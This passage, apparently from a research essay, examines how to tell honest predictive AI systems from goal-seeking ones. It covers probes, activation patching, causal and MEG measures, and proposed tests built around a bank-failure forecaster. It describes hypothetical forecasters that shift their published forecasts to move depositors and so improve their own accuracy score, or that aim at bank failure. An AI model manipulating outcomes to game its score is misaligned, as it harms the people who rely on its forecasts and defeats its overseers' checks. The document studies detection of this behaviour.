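Their probes could detect the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and in all three families the signal was stronger in larger models. They then used *activation patching*, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. If the activity at the line break carries the plan, activity copied from a couplet with a different rhyme should change how the new line ends.

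Control over the rhyme passed from the rhyming word in the previous line to the line break in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. This happened at around layer 30, and five attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information between positions in a text) accounted for about 90% of the effect. In every other model, patching at the line break had almost no effect, even where the probe's signal was strong. Those models continued to use the rhyming word while generating text.

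This result shows that a probe can easily read information from a network even when that information doesn't affect what the network does. The other models may still plan, because the patching tested for a plan only at the line break, and a plan could be elsewhere or take another form.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) extends the search to programming. In multi-step coding tasks, certain attention heads encode the next operation. The researchers could put this encoding into words several tokens before the model began writing the code for that operation. This is closer to a goal than a rhyme is, because each operation serves the larger task.

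Even a plan that demonstrably controls a model's output doesn't show that the model is instrumental. People who write couplets and programs plan ahead, so working out where a line is heading helps a network predict their text. Training encourages this directly, because activity at one position can improve the predictions at later ones. A plan to end a line on "rabbit" also concerns only the model's own text, which MacDermott and colleagues considered a poor target for measuring goals. For the bank forecaster, the relevant evidence would be a plan about depositors.

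Finding that the forecaster represents depositors' reactions would not be enough either, because an honest forecaster also needs this information to reach the self-consistent forecast. But a researcher could repeat the earlier comparison of strong and weak influence by finding the network activity that represents how strongly depositors react and switching it from strong to weak. As before, only a forecaster that maximises its score should change its answer. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It would work only if the researcher could find and change that activity without changing anything else the network represents about the bank.

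## Where the criteria disagree and whether any tests the distinction

The causal definition, the agent-or-device test and MEG often give different verdicts on the same predictive model. The table shows what each implies for eight systems. "Published" means a paper states the result for that kind of system or proves it for a class that includes it. "Derived" means no paper states the result, but it follows from the published definitions. "Undetermined" means the definitions don't settle the case, or nobody has the information needed to apply them.

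| System | Causal definition | Agent-or-device test | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base language model | Not an agent (derived) | Agent if the likeliest next words come free, otherwise even odds (derived) | Maximal towards its own text at temperature 0 (published) |
| Base language model with its training | Agent if the graph includes the training score, otherwise not (derived) | Same as for the frozen model (derived) | Undetermined |
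| Prompted assistant | Undetermined | Undetermined | Positive towards almost any requested result (derived) |
| Model in a tool loop | Agent if it learns of changes in what its actions do and adapts to them (derived) | Undetermined | Positive towards any result it achieves more often than chance (derived) |
| Oracle without influence | Not an agent if frozen; with its training, an agent if the graph includes the score (derived) | Agent, or even odds against a fair set of devices (derived) | Zero towards the outcome (published); up to the maximum towards the score (derived) |
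| Oracle with influence | As for the oracle without influence, unless it seeks a fixed outcome (derived) | Agent, whether honest or manipulative (derived) | Often above zero towards the outcome, even if honest (derived) |
| World model trained to predict | As for the oracle without influence (derived) | Even odds if the devices include the known dynamics (derived) | Zero towards the environment without a planner (published) |
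| World model trained on value | With its training, an agent if the graph includes its prediction error (derived) | Undetermined | Zero towards the environment without a planner (published) |

All the published entries concern MEG, and they rest on two general results from MacDermott and colleagues. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs if the class of utility functions is broad enough, and no system is goal-directed towards something it can't affect. None of these entries came from running a criterion on a trained language model.

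The positive entries follow from a formula in the same paper. As the rationality parameter $\beta$ rises, the quality of MEG's prediction changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[U],$$

which is the system's average utility minus that of the policy used to predict it. The quality has a single peak, and at $\beta = 0$ the predicted choices are random. MEG is therefore above zero exactly when the system's average utility differs from what random choices would get. An assistant does better than random strings of words on almost any request, so it gets a positive score on nearly all of them. A world model connected to a planner also scores above zero towards the reward, whether it learned to predict exact states or only values, because accurate predictions help the planner more than random ones. A positive score is therefore weak evidence of a goal unless it is also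 large.

### Why the verdicts differ

The criteria disagree partly because they examine different units. The causal definition separates a frozen model from the same model with its training, because only training responds to a change in what the outputs bring about. The agent-or-device test is applied to a log of outputs, so it can't show how the system came to produce them. MEG could in principle cover training too, by treating the finished network as training's "decision" and the training score as the target. But the entry is undetermined because MEG's maximum score grows with the number of options, so the result would depend heavily on how many networks the researcher counted as possible.

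The choice of variables is a second cause of disagreement. The sealed bank forecaster with its training is an agent if the graph includes its score, but not if the graph omits it. Kenton and colleagues recommend using logically independent variables, meaning that no value of one rules out a value of another. If "the score" just means the distance between forecast and outcome, it breaks this rule, since a forecast of 100% for a bank that fails can't have a large error. But if the score is a number that a computer calculates and uses to adjust the network's weights, it satisfies the rule, because the developer could set that number to anything. On this advice, the score belongs in the graph during training and should be left out once the developer stops computing it.

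Suppose the newspaper prints the forecasts, and the graph leaves out the score and contains only the forecast and the bank's fate. A forecaster rewarded in training whenever a bank fails learns to announce 100%, because gloomy forecasts alarm depositors. If they calmed depositors instead, it would learn to announce 0%. If forecasts had no effect, it would stop responding to changes in the failure rate, so the edge from the bank's fate is terminal and the algorithm finds an agent whose goal is bank failure. An honest forecaster keeps following the failure rate even when its forecasts have no effect, so the algorithm correctly finds no agent. But it also finds no agent when a forecaster manipulates depositors to improve its accuracy score, because that forecaster keeps following the failure rate too.

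The criteria also differ in what they assume. The agent-or-device test usually builds facts about the environment into the agent explanation, which can move the verdict on a language model from even odds to near certainty. The general version by Orseau and colleagues also allows an agent that is uncertain about its environment and learns about it, although their maze runs used a known map. MEG also requires knowledge of what each action leads to, but it compares the goal with random choice instead of a list of devices. The causal definition assumes that the researcher can change how the world works and inform the system of the change.

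Finally, only the causal definition asks what would happen under conditions that the researcher hasn't observed. This matters less if the log already includes occasions when the outputs had effects. Take the strong influence from the earlier example, where announcing a failure probability of $p$ makes the true chance $0.2 + 0.6p$. An honest forecaster answers 50% ten times, while one that maximises its score might answer 100% ten times. The agent-or-device formulas, with eleven possible answers, give these results:

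| Forecaster | Supposed goal | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | State the self-consistent forecast | 0.9999 |
| Honest | Get the best realised score | 0.000005 |
| Score-maximising | Get the best realised score | 0.94 |

When each forecaster is tested against the goal that fits it, the honest one looks more like an agent than the manipulative one. The manipulative forecaster can maximise its score equally well by answering 0% or 100%, so its goal predicts its answers less exactly. The log is still good evidence of which goal fits. Under the weak influence, however, both forecasters would answer 50% every time, and no method that relies on the log alone could tell them apart.

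### Does every verdict depend on the observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that each of four properties an agent needs depends on a choice the observer has to make.

The first is a boundary. A person using a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick, depending on the activity. For a learning program with a neural network, the boundary could include the random number generator and every layer, or only the last few layers. The choice matters in practice for language models, because including or excluding the program that samples words can move MEG from near zero to its maximum.

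An agent must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues rely here on the fact that the causal definition depends on which variables are chosen.

A system must also have a goal, but a generous enough observer can assign one to almost anything. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour. The observer needs an extra principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to rule these goals out.

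Lastly, an agent must adapt. A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself must change. Because of the same ambiguity, the causal definition doesn't settle whether the prompted assistant is an agent.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They claim that some systems, or many, get different verdicts about causes and adaptation in different frames. This doesn't show that every verdict varies. For example, if nobody reads a forecast before the bank's fate is settled, the forecaster has no influence on the bank in any graph that records the facts correctly, and its MEG towards the bank's failure is zero for every utility function.

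In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion from Dennett's own view. If attributing a goal is justified whenever it helps somebody predict a system, several attributions can be equally valid, each in its own context. Anyone who then treats a high score on a goal-directedness measure as the discovery of a goal inside the system is again assuming that goals are objective internal properties, which Dennett's approach was supposed to avoid. They also cite research on mice whose brains appear to track progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. If networks work similarly, a search for a stored goal could fail even in a system that reliably reaches its goal.

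The best reply is that a verdict relative to a frame can still guide a decision if whoever gives it states the frame. An engineer who calls a bridge safe means safe for a certain load, and the county can use that to decide which lorries to allow. A newspaper deciding whether to print bank forecasts can state its frame just as specifically. The unit might be the frozen network together with the developer's method of choosing between versions, the variables might be the forecast, the bank's fate and the score, and the change being tested might be whether the forecast is printed. Two observers who disagree about whether to call the forecaster an agent can still run the same experiment and see whether its forecast moves from 50% to 100% as depositors become more attentive.

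Neither pair of arguments rules this out. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using goal-directedness measures as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions prominent and apply the measures in suitable settings. However, while the reply can justify "this forecaster will exploit this kind of influence", a general certificate that a system "is not an agent" would be much harder to defend.

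### What a usable test must do

A test that separates epistemic from instrumental systems would have to meet five requirements:

1. *It doesn't count accuracy alone as instrumental.* Every good predictor responds to changes in the failure rate, so this response can't be enough.
2. *It detects influence-seeking where influence exists.* If forecasts affect banks, the test must catch a forecaster that chooses them for that effect.
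3. *It separates a predictor from the agents it predicts.* A language model that continues a speculator's memo writes goal-directed text, whether or not the network has a goal.
4. *It runs on a frozen network.* A regulator will usually receive a finished model and have no means of retraining it.
5. *It holds in new conditions.* A forecaster that is honest in a test with little at stake might behave differently when a whole country reads its forecasts.

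The causal definition fails the first requirement when the graph includes the score, and the agent-or-device test usually fails it too. Three ideas from the preceding analysis do better: looking for a path from the prediction through the outcome to the utility, changing how strongly the forecast influences the outcome while keeping the honest forecast fixed, and comparing MEG towards the outcome with MEG towards the score. No paper has proposed any of them as a complete test of the distinction.

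| Requirement | Path through the outcome | Change of influence | MEG comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone doesn't count | Met | Met | Only with a balanced set of cases |
| Detects influence-seeking | Shows only where it could pay | Yes for score-seeking, no for a fixed goal | Yes for a fixed goal, poorly for score-seeking |
| Separates predictor from predicted agents | No | Partly | No |
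| Runs on a frozen network | No | Partly | Yes, if people's reactions are known |
| Holds in new conditions | No | Only for the kinds of influence tried | No |

#### The path through the outcome

The sealed forecaster has no such path under this analysis, but once the newspaper prints the forecasts during training, the path exists for both honest and manipulative forecasters.

A regulator with a frozen network can't apply the analysis to it, because nothing computes a score any more. The regulator would have to ask the developer how training worked. Even then, a missing path is reassuring only about the training set-up, not about influence the network first gains after release. The analysis is therefore most useful to a developer who is still choosing how to train a forecaster.

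#### Changing the influence

A newspaper could carry out this test with a simple rule for its editor. For some randomly chosen banks the editor prints the forecaster's answer, and for the others the editor prints "50%" instead. If the editor prints a share $s$ of the answers, the average chance of failure after an answer of $p$ is

$$0.5 + 0.6s\,(p - 0.5).$$

Printing every answer gives the strong influence, and printing a third of them gives the weak one. The self-consistent forecast is 50% for any $s$. Kenton and colleagues analysed a related setup in which a human can override a program's actions, and found that an agent's best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. A forecaster that seeks influence should therefore respond to the editor's rule if it knows the rule.

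The formula also provides a control. A score-maximiser gains from leaving 50% only when $s$ is above five sixths, so if the forecast changes when the editor goes from printing a sixth of the answers to printing half, the score can't be the reason. The forecaster may have misunderstood the rule, or the new wording may have affected its answer in some other way. This control matters for a frozen language model, which can learn about the editor's rule only from the prompt.

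The researcher can check whether a shift comes from the network or from a character by asking for the same forecast from several supposed authors. If the forecasts change with the editor's rule only when the author is a speculator, the character is the more likely explanation. If they also change when the author is a careful statistician with no stake in the score, there is more reason to suspect the network. This isn't conclusive, because human forecasters sometimes chase scores too, and a model that only predicts human writing might reproduce that.

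The editor's rule doesn't remove the test's blind spot for fixed goals, such as simply wanting banks to fail.

It is also hard to know whether a result will carry over to new conditions. A forecaster that behaves honestly when the prompt only describes an editor may behave differently when real depositors are reading. Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching systems act in realistic simulations with other agents, without trying to measure the systems' goals. Simulated depositors would make the influence test more realistic. But Rajcic and Søgaard concede that people's use of AI keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic today may not match later use.

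#### Comparing MEG scores

MEG is better suited to fixed goals. Suppose half of the banks fail with probability $0.32 + 0.6p$ after a forecast of $p$, and the other half with probability $0.08 + 0.6p$, so the self-consistent forecasts are 80% and 20%, respectively. Forecasts come in steps of ten percentage points. The table uses the optional minus sign for results worse than chance.

| Forecaster | Its two answers | MEG towards failure | MEG towards realised score | MEG towards matching the true chance |
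|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80%, 20% | 0 | 0.37 | 2.40 |
| Maximises its score | 100%, 0% | 0 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Wants banks to fail | 100%, 100% | 2.40 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

Comparing failure with realised score identifies the forecaster whose goal is bank failure. It separates the other two only by degree, since both measure as more directed towards realised score than towards failure. The last column separates them clearly, because it measures how close the forecast is to the true chance of failure after publication and gives no credit for making the outcome easier to predict.

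This works only because the two kinds of bank balance out. If the researcher had tested only the first kind, the honest forecaster would have scored 0.50 towards failure and 0.37 towards its realised score. It would have seemed more directed towards causing failures than towards its score, only because an honest answer of 80% causes more failures than a random answer would. The theorem about intermediate events from MacDermott and colleagues doesn't settle the comparison, because a forecaster's score depends directly on the forecast as well as on whether the bank fails.

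Researchers can apply MEG to a frozen network, but they have to know how depositors would react to every possible forecast, including unpublished ones. MEG also measures only outputs, so a model that accurately predicts a saboteur's text gets the same score as the saboteur. The result applies only to the situations tested.

The change-of-influence test comes closest to meeting the requirements, and a balanced MEG measurement would detect the fixed goals it misses. Together they would give reasonably good evidence about a forecaster in conditions like those tested, but neither can show how it will behave under an untested kind of influence.

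### Reasoning about its own computation

The strongest objection to the distinction is that a pure predictor may still have to reason instrumentally about itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises this point when considering whether predictors can compete with agents. A system has limited internal resources, such as time and attention, and will predict badly if it manages them badly. The paper notes that a model with a prediction task can still use agent-like planning to manage them, which brings additional alignment concerns.

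For example, a bank forecaster with ten seconds to answer might spend them analyzing the balance sheet or depositors' habits. If it picks the balance sheet because that will improve its forecast more, it has chosen an action for its effect. A capable predictor probably makes many such choices. If that is enough to make it instrumental, there may be no powerful epistemic systems for a test to distinguish from instrumental ones.

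The best reply is that choosing which file to read first changes the forecaster's estimate but not the bank's chance of failure after any given forecast. Reading the most informative survey first doesn't bias a statistician. An epistemic system is defined by what shapes its *outputs*, and even if a plan determined the order of the work, the forecast can still depend only on the evidence examined and what that evidence makes likely.

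The influence test therefore has to compare final forecasts, rather than changes inside the network. When the editor prints more of the answers, depositors' reactions matter more, so an honest forecaster has good reason to spend more time on them. A researcher who looked inside the network would find changes and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was seeking influence. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to networks by using utility functions that take hidden states as input. This might eventually help to distinguish planning about computation from planning about banks, but they have not yet reported such a measurement.

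The reply is weaker when internal resources come from outside the system. A forecaster that has learned to value computing time could try to get more of it by sending requests to other machines, which would be actions in the world. Bengio and colleagues address a related worry about tools by separating the component that acts from the component that has to stay honest. Ordinary, auditable program code controls when to search a database or run a simulation. It may do so only to reduce the error on the current question, and the predictor receives the results only as information to condition on. Training must not teach the predictor to steer the world through these calls. Developers could treat computing time the same way by setting a fixed limit for each question, which the predictor can't extend. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a tool-using version for later work, and their argument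 doesn't cover planning entirely inside the network.

Such planning could still affect the world if more than one forecast would come true. In the earlier bank-run example, a forecaster that repeatedly corrects its forecast internally will end at 10% or 90%, depending on where it starts. If it has learned to start wherever the search tends to finish soonest, a preference about its own computation determines whether there is a bank run, even though the forecast is accurate and the forecaster has no preference about banks. Bengio and colleagues' proposal to let audited code choose among the self-consistent forecasts would prevent this only if the code first finds all of them, rather than accepting whichever one the predictor reaches.
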